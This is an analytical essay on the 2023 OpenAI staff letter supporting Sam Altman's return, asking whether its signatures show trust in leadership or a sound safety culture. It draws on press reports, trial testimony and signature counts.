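# The 2023 OpenAI staff letter and other mass statements of support as evidence about AI lab culture

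## The firing of Sam Altman and the argument built on the staff letter

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Monday night more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to resign and bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Altman returned two days later.

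A mass statement of support is a declaration, like this one, in which a large share of a company's current employees back its leadership. OpenAI's leaders have continued to cite the signatures in response to former directors and researchers who accused them of dishonesty and of neglecting safety. Whether the signatures are good evidence against those accusations depends a good deal on what staff were choosing between that weekend and how much they knew.

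### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this took, so in 2019 the nonprofit created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" business. Investors and employees could hold stakes, but their returns stopped at a fixed multiple (100 times the investment for the first investors), and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the business. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote when the owners' interests might conflict with the mission. Employees signed paperwork accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

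By 2023 the chain of companies had grown longer, though the principle was the same. In the layout that TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes, the nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the staff and the investors, and it owned most of the operating business. Microsoft had a minority interest. (OpenAI has since replaced this layout. The for-profit is now a public benefit corporation, which, according to OpenAI, the nonprofit still controls.)

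Six people sat on the board that November: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, none of whom held equity in OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, and Sutskever and the outsiders together had four of the six votes. Altman had presented this power as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

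### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded after a review that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's ability to do its job. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

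On Saturday the directors discussed taking Altman back. They also talked to Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever described the merger talks in sworn pretrial testimony in 2025. He did not know which side had approached the other first, and said that practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly. He also recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would contradict its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission.

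Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The board turned him down and named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who chose to join them.

By the end of Monday, the day the letter came out, 747 of 770 employees had signed it and threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati put her name first, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article on the journalist Karen Hao's history of the company. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologizing for his part in the firing. The other three directors held out, and The Irish Times reported that they were ready to test whether staff would quit.

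The board gave way on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favorable to him. Its new members were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, who would lead it, and the economist Larry Summers. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and Altman accepted an outside investigation of his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal".

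### What the directors had heard about Altman

Much of the case against Altman came from inside the company. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed and had been considering this for at least a year. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion of the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Toner gave her own list in May 2024, as reported in Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI startup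 fund, and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" to the directors and sent supporting documents. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes one of the safety episodes in more detail. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

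Altman gave evidence in May 2026 in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company, and rejected the testimony that he was dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had taken several of the memo's stories from Murati without checking them with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

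Neither side describes Altman's firing as a fight between caution and speed. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the directors had acted to protect their ability to supervise the company and had no wish to slow its work (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Taylor and Summers reject much of what Toner says but agree with her on this point. They cited the WilmerHale review's finding that the decision did not arise from worries about the pace of development (Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). Giving a director wrong information about safety checks is indirectly a safety problem, but nobody asked the staff that weekend to choose between a faster OpenAI and a safer one.

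### The silent-majority argument

Safety culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organization raise, hear and act on safety concerns. The phrase entered the OpenAI dispute in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted this line alongside Toner's charges. Leike was describing a workplace of many hundreds of people, most of whom had said nothing in public, so it was unclear whether they agreed with him.

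The silent-majority argument is that a mass statement of support answers such questions and so corrects the picture that a few public critics give. The argument is stronger than its opponents tend to admit. Public critics are self-selected, since researchers who have fallen out with management have more reason to publish an open letter than contented ones do. Ten outspoken critics would be 1.3% of a staff of 770, and people who volunteered because they were unhappy are a poor sample of staff opinion. In November 2023, by contrast, 97% of the staff signed the letter, which leaves very little room for selection. Many of them worked more closely with Altman than any outside director did, and two of the people who had supplied the case against him also signed.

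Insiders can also misjudge what their colleagues think, which supports the argument. Sutskever, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. A critic who reports that "many people here are worried" could be as wrong as he was, and a count of names gives some protection against that.

Taylor has come close to making the argument in public. When Toner gave her account on a podcast in May 2024, he replied in a statement, printed by Fox Business, that "over 95% of employees including senior leadership" had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. Brockman has used the same figure. He recalled that the show of support was so overwhelming it briefly crashed Google Docs, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Neither man said that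 OpenAI's safety culture was therefore sound. But Toner had accused Altman of lying to the board and misinforming it about safety, and citing the 95% answers her accusations only if the signatures bear on whether they were true.

The argument also assumes that critics are few because few people have criticisms, but there was at least one other reason. Hetzner reported that departing employees had faced a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticizing the company at the risk of losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to stay free to speak. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have existed. The clause applied to departing employees, so it does little to explain why current staff signed a letter, but it makes the small number of public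 critics weaker evidence of contentment.

Another difficulty is that Leike's complaint and most of Toner's detail became public six months after the letter. Fortune (2024) noted that dozens of people were still working on safety at OpenAI after that spring's departures, and asked whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt able to say so. The letter could not answer those questions because it was written the previous November.

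### Three claims the letter might support

People who cite the letter often slide between claims that need quite different evidence. It helps to give them names.

1. The preference claim: staff preferred Altman's return to the alternatives then on offer.
2. The trust claim: staff trusted the company's leadership.
3. The culture claim: the company's safety culture was sound.

The preference claim is close to what the signers wrote. It is also modest, because the alternatives on 20 November were so bad. Staff could work for a second interim chief executive in three days, under directors who would not explain themselves, or they could leave for Microsoft. A planned sale of employee shares was also in doubt. Someone could think poorly of Altman and still sign. Sutskever is the clearest case. He confirmed under oath that the memo had stated his view of Altman when he wrote it, and Ortutay and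 O'Brien reported that he said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He was one of more than 700 signers, and a very unusual one, so his case shows only that the preference claim can be true of a signer when the trust claim is not. Knowing how common this was would require evidence about the other signers.

Employees' limited information also weakens the trust claim. Sutskever had sent his memo to three people, using a form of disappearing email. Most employees had heard nothing from the board except the phrase about candor, and an internal memo that week ruled out "malfeasance". Any trust they expressed was based on their own dealings with Altman, which for some were extensive, and not on any of the documents that had persuaded the directors.

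People can trust a chief executive completely and still work in a place where bad news often fails to reach those who need it. Their trust may even make them see less need for ways to raise concerns without going through him. The most direct evidence about the culture claim is what happens to someone who objects. In October 2026, shortly after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly until then, but now feared that their former colleagues were afraid to. The 2023 memo is the same type of evidence, and it is also mixed. Two of the company's most senior people took their worries to the board, and the board acted on them. But Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them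 disappear".

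## What the letter said and who signed it

The letter is short and mostly about the directors. After praising the company and its staff, the signers accuse the board of putting all their work at risk by the way it fired Altman and removed Brockman. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the charges at length. The signers say OpenAI's leadership team asked many times for specific facts, but the directors "never provided any written evidence". They say the leadership team suggested that the directors resign in favor of a qualified board and worked with them "around the clock" on a settlement. Yet within two days of firing Altman, they say, the board also replaced Murati, "against the best interests of the company". Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* also mentions an accusation of bad faith.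 The signers also fault the directors for the remark, which Sutskever later recalled under oath, that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission.

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) lists the signers' demands. They wanted all the current directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign. Hurd, a former Texas congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. The staff stayed even though D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not join. The list was partly a negotiating position, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer cared about any particular demand.

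The letter's threat is softer than the news coverage suggested. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who said about 500 staff, besides Murati, Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, were saying they would resign. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Two sentences later they wrote more firmly that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board meets the demands, but they set no date. An employee could sign in support of the demands without clearly promising to leave.

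Leaving would also have been fairly easy, given Microsoft's offer, which the letter cites. Other companies were recruiting too, and The Irish Times reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. But an earlier threat had not been carried out. In *Turmoil at OpenAI*, The Verge's running coverage, Heath and Davis reported on Saturday that there would be mass resignations if the board did not reach a deal by 5 p.m. The deadline passed without a deal or mass resignations, and the talks continued. The board gave way before Monday's threat could be tested. A former employee later called that threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which cites Business Insider.

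### Which claims the text supports

People draw three claims from the letter, but in it the signers state only the preference claim, which is that they wanted Altman back and did not want to work under this board.

The trust claim is harder to support. The signers don't praise Altman in the letter, and they mention him only when they describe his firing and the Microsoft subsidiary and when they demand his return. They never deny that he had been less than candid with the directors. They complain that the directors would not show their evidence, which is a fair complaint whether or not the evidence was good. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (Wolfe, 2023), Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked what number would count as a "vote of no confidence" if 95% did not. That description seems right to me, but the signers may have lost confidence in the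 board without thinking highly of Altman.

There is still some evidence of trust. The signers objected to Murati's removal and could have asked for her return under a new board to calm things down, but they asked for Altman. They also described the leadership team's conduct that weekend favorably throughout. Their demand for Altman reasonably suggests that most signers found him acceptable as chief executive, and that many thought much better of him than that, though they did not write this.

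The letter contains almost nothing about the culture claim. Near the top, the signers list the company's work on AI safety and governance among its achievements. They do not discuss whether employees could raise safety concerns, whether managers acted on them, or whether the board had received accurate accounts of safety reviews. They had little reason to, because Lightcap had told staff in a memo on Saturday, according to Heath and Davis, that the firing was not a response to "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". An employee who believed the memo would have thought on Monday that safety was not in dispute, and could hardly have signed the letter to express a judgment about it.

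Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, had publicly said he wanted to slow AI progress down significantly, as Patel and Nishball (2023) noted in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*. Some staff may have signed partly to avoid working for someone with that view. The letter objects to the change of interim chief executive, but it doesn't mention Shear or his opinions.

### The count

The number of signatures rose throughout Monday, and much of the disagreement between sources is due to their checking at different times. The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early figure of 505, which Engadget reproduced. Maginative updated its article three times during the day. The times below are probably US Eastern, because Engadget reported the count passing 700 at 2:33 p.m. Eastern, shortly after Maginative did. All percentages are based on a staff of 770.

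| Time | Signatures | Share of 770 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 505 | 66% | Swisher, in Engadget |
| Monday, 11:45 a.m. | more than 650 | 84% | Maginative |
| Monday, 2:11 p.m. | more than 700 | 91% | Maginative |
| Monday, 6:58 p.m. | 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of Monday | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |
| Tuesday morning | 749 | 97% | Wolfe |

Reports also differ on the size of the staff. Swisher put it at 700, and Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, put it at "about 700". The 505 signatures are 72% of 700 but 66% of 770. The 770 figure appears to cover only full-time employees, as contractors apparently could not sign.

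News outlets also kept using older counts after newer ones were available. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave "at least 725" on the Tuesday. Months later, Gizmodo used 738. The "over 95%" that Taylor cited in 2024 is equally consistent with 737 or 738 and with the later totals.

The best final figure is 747 of 770, or 97%, which The Irish Times attributed to people with direct knowledge of the matter. Wolfe, who disclosed that her husband worked at OpenAI and had signed, may have counted two late additions. No published list confirms either number. The fullest public copy, which The New York Times obtained, has 702 names, and it was still the latest published version that Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) found almost a year later. The last 45 or so signatures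 are known only from what unnamed people told reporters. There is no particular reason to doubt them, and even 702 is 91% of the staff, but without a complete list outsiders cannot tell exactly who refused.

### How the names were collected

The signing began in the middle of the night. According to a timeline in Creator Economy's *OpenAI*, which appears to use San Francisco time, Sutskever told staff at about 9 p.m. on Sunday that Altman would not return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced his plans for Altman and Brockman at about 11 p.m. The letter was circulating by about 2 a.m., and Sutskever signed it at around 5 a.m. If Maginative's times are Eastern, more than 650 people, over four-fifths of the company, had signed by 8:45 a.m. in San Francisco, about seven hours after the letter began circulating.

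Brockman recalled that many employees had canceled their Thanksgiving plans and were meeting in homes around the Bay Area, where they packed into backyards to give speeches about what to do next, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Such gatherings make it easy to organize quickly, but they also make it hard to treat the 747 signatures as independent judgments.

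Employees signed in a shared Google document, which Brockman remembered crashing. This reportedly made adding a name slow, so some people may have signed late because they had to wait, not because they hesitated. Copies listing the signatories leaked at 505, 667 and 702 signatures. From Monday morning, anyone at OpenAI could therefore check whether a colleague had signed, and anyone with a staff directory could work out who had not. The first 505 signatories included many of the people who ran the company, among them Murati, Lightcap and the vice president in charge of personnel.

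It is less clear who wrote the text. Shontell, *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, wrote on Monday that she understood a venture capital firm invested in OpenAI had helped draft it. She named neither the firm nor her source, and the claim remains unconfirmed. It is plausible, because the investors were working toward the same end as the letter. On Saturday, Heath and Davis had relayed a *Forbes* report that some investors were considering how to make the board's position "untenable", partly through a "mass revolt by senior researchers". *The Irish Times* reported that by Monday venture capitalists were exploring legal action against the board.

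The wording suggests that somebody close to OpenAI's executives drafted the letter. Much of it concerns what the leadership team and the directors had said to each other in private negotiations, and InformationWeek concluded from it that the leadership team was behind the plan to bring Altman back. Very few of the signers can have been in those meetings. The rest were repeating what their managers had told them or trusting whoever had written the draft. The demands were still their own, since people often sign petitions that others have written, but only a handful of the signers could vouch for the charges about the negotiations from first-hand knowledge.

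### The posts on X

Staff had publicly shown support for Altman before the letter existed. On Saturday evening he posted on X that he loved the OpenAI team, and many employees reposted him with a heart. Several sources told Heath and Davis that the hearts were meant to show the board who would leave to follow Altman to a new company. Some observers instead took the hearts as a sign that he was already coming back, and Business Insider (2023) attributed the weekend's cryptic posts to Altman and "some loyalists (or those wanting to look it)".

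The scale is also uncertain. Patel and Nishball called it "the night of a hundred hearts" but also wrote that most employees, including Murati, had publicly given their support. A hundred people would have been only 13% of the staff.

Employees posted a second wave of messages early on Monday, soon after Microsoft's announcement, according to NDTV's *Nothing Without Its People* (2023). This time they posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Abrams and Williams (2023), in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, wrote that hundreds of employees took part and compared the posts to the "I'm Spartacus" scene, in which one man after another claims to be the wanted rebel. Murati and Lightcap both posted the sentence, according to Quartz, and Altman replied to most of his former colleagues with a heart.

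Posting was easier and less risky than signing, because it took a few seconds and committed nobody to resigning. The slogan was also vague enough for almost anyone at the company to agree with, including someone who thought the board had been right about Altman but had handled the firing badly. Murati, whose screenshots filled much of Sutskever's memo, could post it without contradicting anything in them. But unlike the letter, the posts had Altman as an audience. He might soon be running the company again, and he was reading them and replying one by one, so an employee who wanted to be seen as loyal had a good opportunity.

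The slogan adds little to the letter as evidence, because largely the same people posted it and signed the letter within a few hours of each other. The hearts are a little more informative. Microsoft had not yet offered everyone a job on Saturday night, and if Heath and Davis's sources were right, people posted hearts to signal that they were willing to follow Altman to a company that did not exist. Hearts posted for that reason are better evidence of personal loyalty than signatures on Monday, but nobody knows how many were.

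### Who was missing

If 747 people signed, 23 did not. Their names are not public. The copy available to outsiders has 702 names, which leaves out 68 employees, about 45 of whom must have signed later the same day. Without other evidence, someone missing from that copy is therefore about twice as likely to have signed as not. Some of the 68 may have been on leave or away from their computers that weekend.

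Other evidence about a few individuals shows that not everyone missing from the 702-name copy supported the board. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team led by Leike and Sutskever, refused to sign. Leike's name was missing too, but he had publicly called for the board to resign.

A small comparison suggests that the missing names were not spread evenly across the company. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI published a paper on using one language model to explain what individual neurons in another respond to. The paper had ten authors, several of whom worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. One had left OpenAI about eight weeks before the firing. Of the nine who could have signed, two were among the first 505 names and five were on the 702-name copy, compared with the eight expected at the company-wide rate.

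If the 68 missing employees had been scattered at random, the chance of four or more of these nine being missing would be about 1 in 200. That figure overstates the evidence, because people looked into this paper when its authors seemed to be absent, and with enough papers and teams to choose from, someone will always find one with a gap. Nine is also a tiny sample, and the list was unfinished. Leike was one of the four missing authors, and another, Leo Gao, had liked Leike's post calling for the board to go, so even in this group a missing name doesn't necessarily show support for the directors.

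A wider tally from September 2024 further supports the pattern. It covers only people who had left OpenAI by then. Among them were 11 members or close associates of the Superalignment team whose names were not on the 702-name copy and eight whose names were, including Sutskever and another co-founder, John Schulman. Kokotajlo, one of the 11, has said that about 30 people at OpenAI worked on long-term AI safety, a figure Sherwood News repeats. If the two groups are roughly the same, more than a third of the safety staff had not signed when 91% of the company had. The groups may not match exactly, since the 11 include some policy and governance staff and at least one person who may not have been a full-time employee. But the tally leaves out any safety researchers who had not signed and were still at OpenAI, so the true share could be higher.

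None of this shows that most safety researchers refused, and some of the 11 probably signed on Monday evening. But the company-wide percentage is weak evidence on a question about safety, because 30 people are only about 4% of a staff of 770. If all 30 had refused and everyone else had signed, the letter would still have had 96% support.

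## Why people signed and what refusing cost: testimony and interviews

Few signers have publicly explained, under their own names, why they signed. Most of those who have were testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. Witnesses risk punishment if they lie, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But these witnesses were recalling a chaotic weekend about two or more years later, and lawyers had called them because their evidence helped one side. Some also own a stake in OpenAI or run a company that competes with it. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it did not have to decide why anyone had signed the letter.

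### Signing to keep OpenAI from falling apart

Sutskever testified twice, in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026. In court, he said of changing sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He also called it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*.

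He probably did not invent this reason later. On the day he signed, he wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could "to reunite the company" (Fortune, 2023). He was writing to colleagues he had just angered, which may have shaped his words, but the statement matches what he said under oath.

Sutskever has interests on both sides. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he now runs a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence, and a lawyer for OpenAI said he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because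 of his stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been worried about losing his equity.

Nothing in his testimony suggests that he signed because he had come to think better of Altman. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer took him through the memo's account of how Altman had handled the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and asked him whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, although he admitted that he had known the story only second-hand. But by Monday he had changed his estimate of what the firing would do to the company. He had misjudged how employees would react, and because he spent most of the weekend off the internet, he did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in the staff. According to Hemmadi, he changed sides after Microsoft had made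 its offer and most employees had threatened to quit. If that order is right, other people's signatures were part of his reason for signing.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury on 7 May 2026 that she had signed only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to AI safety, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She had understood at the time that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

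Campbell therefore signed for a safety reason, though not one that people usually have in mind when they cite the letter. She preferred OpenAI to Microsoft on safety. She also testified that xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Neither comparison shows that she thought OpenAI's approach was good. Piedmont Exedra's daily trial coverage reports that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She left after OpenAI told her team at the end of 2024 that the team would be dissolved.

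Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and because she has since left OpenAI over safety, she might well remember being more reluctant to sign than she was. But her remark about xAI did not help Musk, so she does not seem to have shaped her testimony to suit his side. She could also have testified that colleagues or managers pressed her to sign, but press reports of her testimony don't mention any such pressure.

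### Mira Murati

Murati had supplied evidence against Altman, but she also put her name first on the letter. In recorded testimony shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had created chaos, had at times deceived her and others, and had undermined her as technology chief. She also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

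Murati has since founded her own AI company, and her testimony lets her stand by her criticisms without taking responsibility for the firing. But there are also messages from the weekend itself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts between her and Altman over 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Murati kept Altman informed about the board's thinking and told him she hoped Nadella could help undo the choice of Shear. In a separate exchange on Monday, she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. She evidently did fear a breakup of OpenAI at the time.

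The texts also bear on the letter's main complaint, that the directors had never given the leadership team written evidence. Murati, who was the first signer and was leading the company that weekend, told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She had also supplied much of the board's case herself. The letter's complaint could still be accurate, because a conversation is not written evidence, but an ordinary employee reading it would have concluded that the leadership team knew no more than everyone else.

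Toner was scathing about this in her own testimony. She said Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. Murati, she said, had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has a strong motive to blame someone else for the failure of the firing. But Murati did not tell staff about her part in it that weekend, and reports of it surfaced only later. Hundreds of people signed below her without knowing about her role. If they had known, some might have taken the board's charge more seriously, and others might have been angrier with Murati.

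### A shared fear and where it came from

Sutskever, Campbell and Murati worked in different parts of the company and now have different interests, yet all three describe fearing that it would collapse. They very probably did feel that fear. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the company would have collapsed, because they may all have got the idea from the same place. Sutskever recalled that OpenAI's executives had made this argument to the board. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that employees had heard much the same thing, and that they believed OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back at once with a new board. In her view, other outcomes were possible.

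The fear that OpenAI would collapse was also partly self-fulfilling. The company could collapse only if a great many employees left, which is what the signers were threatening to do. Each new signature made collapse more likely if the board held firm, and so gave the next person a better reason to want the board to give in. Someone could sign for that reason alone, with no opinion on whether Altman had misled the directors.

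### Signers who wanted Altman himself

Contented signers have left far fewer accounts of their reasons, but this does not show that they were rare. Musk's lawyers had no reason to call a witness who signed because she admired Altman, and reporters looking for the hidden story of the letter had little reason to quote one. The existing accounts therefore overrepresent discontent among the 747 signers, just as public critics overrepresent it among the staff.

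Three senior researchers resigned on the Friday, before there was any letter to sign or any public offer from Microsoft. Their resignations are better evidence of support for Altman than signatures on the letter. The newsletter SemiAnalysis named two of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, and described them as leaders of the work on GPT-4 and its successor. Their motives may have been mixed, because Pachocki had been close to the disputes that led to the firing. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist the following May. Even so, Pachocki took a risk by resigning that Friday, with no assurance that he would benefit.

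Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay, not merely that she feared the alternative. She distrusted him on some matters but still thought he should run the company. An unnamed employee held a similar position, but because of the money at stake. That employee told Business Insider in December 2023 that Altman was "not the best CEO", in a passage that DailyAI reprinted.

Brockman, who resigned on the Friday, has described the weekend on the record but not under oath. He told Farnam Street, which publishes an interview podcast, that on the morning after the firing he was at Altman's house designing a backup company called "Phoenix". He remembers Sutskever's public change of sides as the moment that changed everything. His account fits what reporters were told Saturday's hearts meant. He can describe the mood among people who came to Altman's house or to the gatherings around the Bay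 Area, but staff with doubts had little reason to share them with him. He is also hardly neutral, since by his own testimony he holds about $30 billion of OpenAI shares.

In a message to the company on 29 November 2023, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked employees for standing firm for one another, the company and its mission, and praised their judgment under stress. He did not describe the signatures as a verdict on himself. He also wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped they could go on working together.

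Altman also knew about the letter before the board received it. In the texts that Field describes, he asked Murati, its first signer, whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Later that morning she told Microsoft's technology chief that Sutskever had signed "our petition". This doesn't make anyone's signature insincere, and Altman also offered in those texts to walk away if that would help. But it makes the letter look less like a spontaneous message from the staff and more like part of a campaign by Altman and his allies.

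McCauley testified that after the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." Her account was given under oath, but it is hearsay, and she had voted to fire Altman. If the reports were accurate, some employees first heard the firing explained by the two men with the most to gain from their anger. The board could have offered its own explanation but chose not to.

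### Anonymous staff on the bluff and the pressure

Business Insider published its interviews with current and former employees less than three weeks after the letter, so the interviewees had much less time to forget or revise their story than the witnesses in court. They also had no need to please a manager, because the outlet did not name them. But readers cannot tell how many people felt as they did, what jobs they had, or whether each of them had signed.

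They said most consistently that they did not want to work for Microsoft. One current employee called it the biggest and slowest of the large technology companies. Sohail adds in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal at the time, and that one employee doubted it would make up for lost OpenAI equity. Campbell had feared Microsoft for quite different reasons, but that fear affected her choice in the same way.

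Interviewees disagreed about how empty the threat to quit was. The person who called it a bluff had already left OpenAI and was relaying what friends there had said. Other insiders said that staff were ready to leave but meant to join other AI startups, which would mean they were bluffing only about going to Microsoft. Either way, the interviews strengthen the claim that signers wanted Altman back. Staff who wanted to avoid Microsoft and expected to lose money if OpenAI broke up had good reasons to want his return, whatever they thought of him.

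Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. The published summaries do not specify who applied it or how. A 3 a.m. call from a manager would be serious pressure and could change the mind of someone who opposed the letter. Almost any open petition creates some pressure as people see their colleagues' names added, but that might only hurry along those who already agreed with it.

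### Toner's claim that staff feared Altman

In the same podcast interview in May 2024, Toner gave fear as a second reason for the staff's response. She said that people at OpenAI were scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics or had experienced retaliation themselves. She said those with the worst experiences found it hard to speak against his return because they feared he would come back and make their lives miserable.

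She spoke on the record, but not under oath, six months after losing her board seat. She had an obvious motive to say that staff were afraid, since 97% of them appeared to reject her decision as a director. She named no employee and described no particular act of retaliation.

Sutskever's memo suggests that Toner did not invent the idea of retaliation afterwards to explain the signatures away. He wrote it before the firing, and one section is headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", so at least one senior colleague had accused Altman of retaliation before anyone knew there would be a letter. The section is weaker evidence than its heading suggests, because Sutskever relied on Murati for it and conceded that he had never asked the head of personnel, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. Toner had read the memo, so her claim is not independent of Sutskever's.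 Murati, the supposed victim, testified that she wanted Altman to keep his job.

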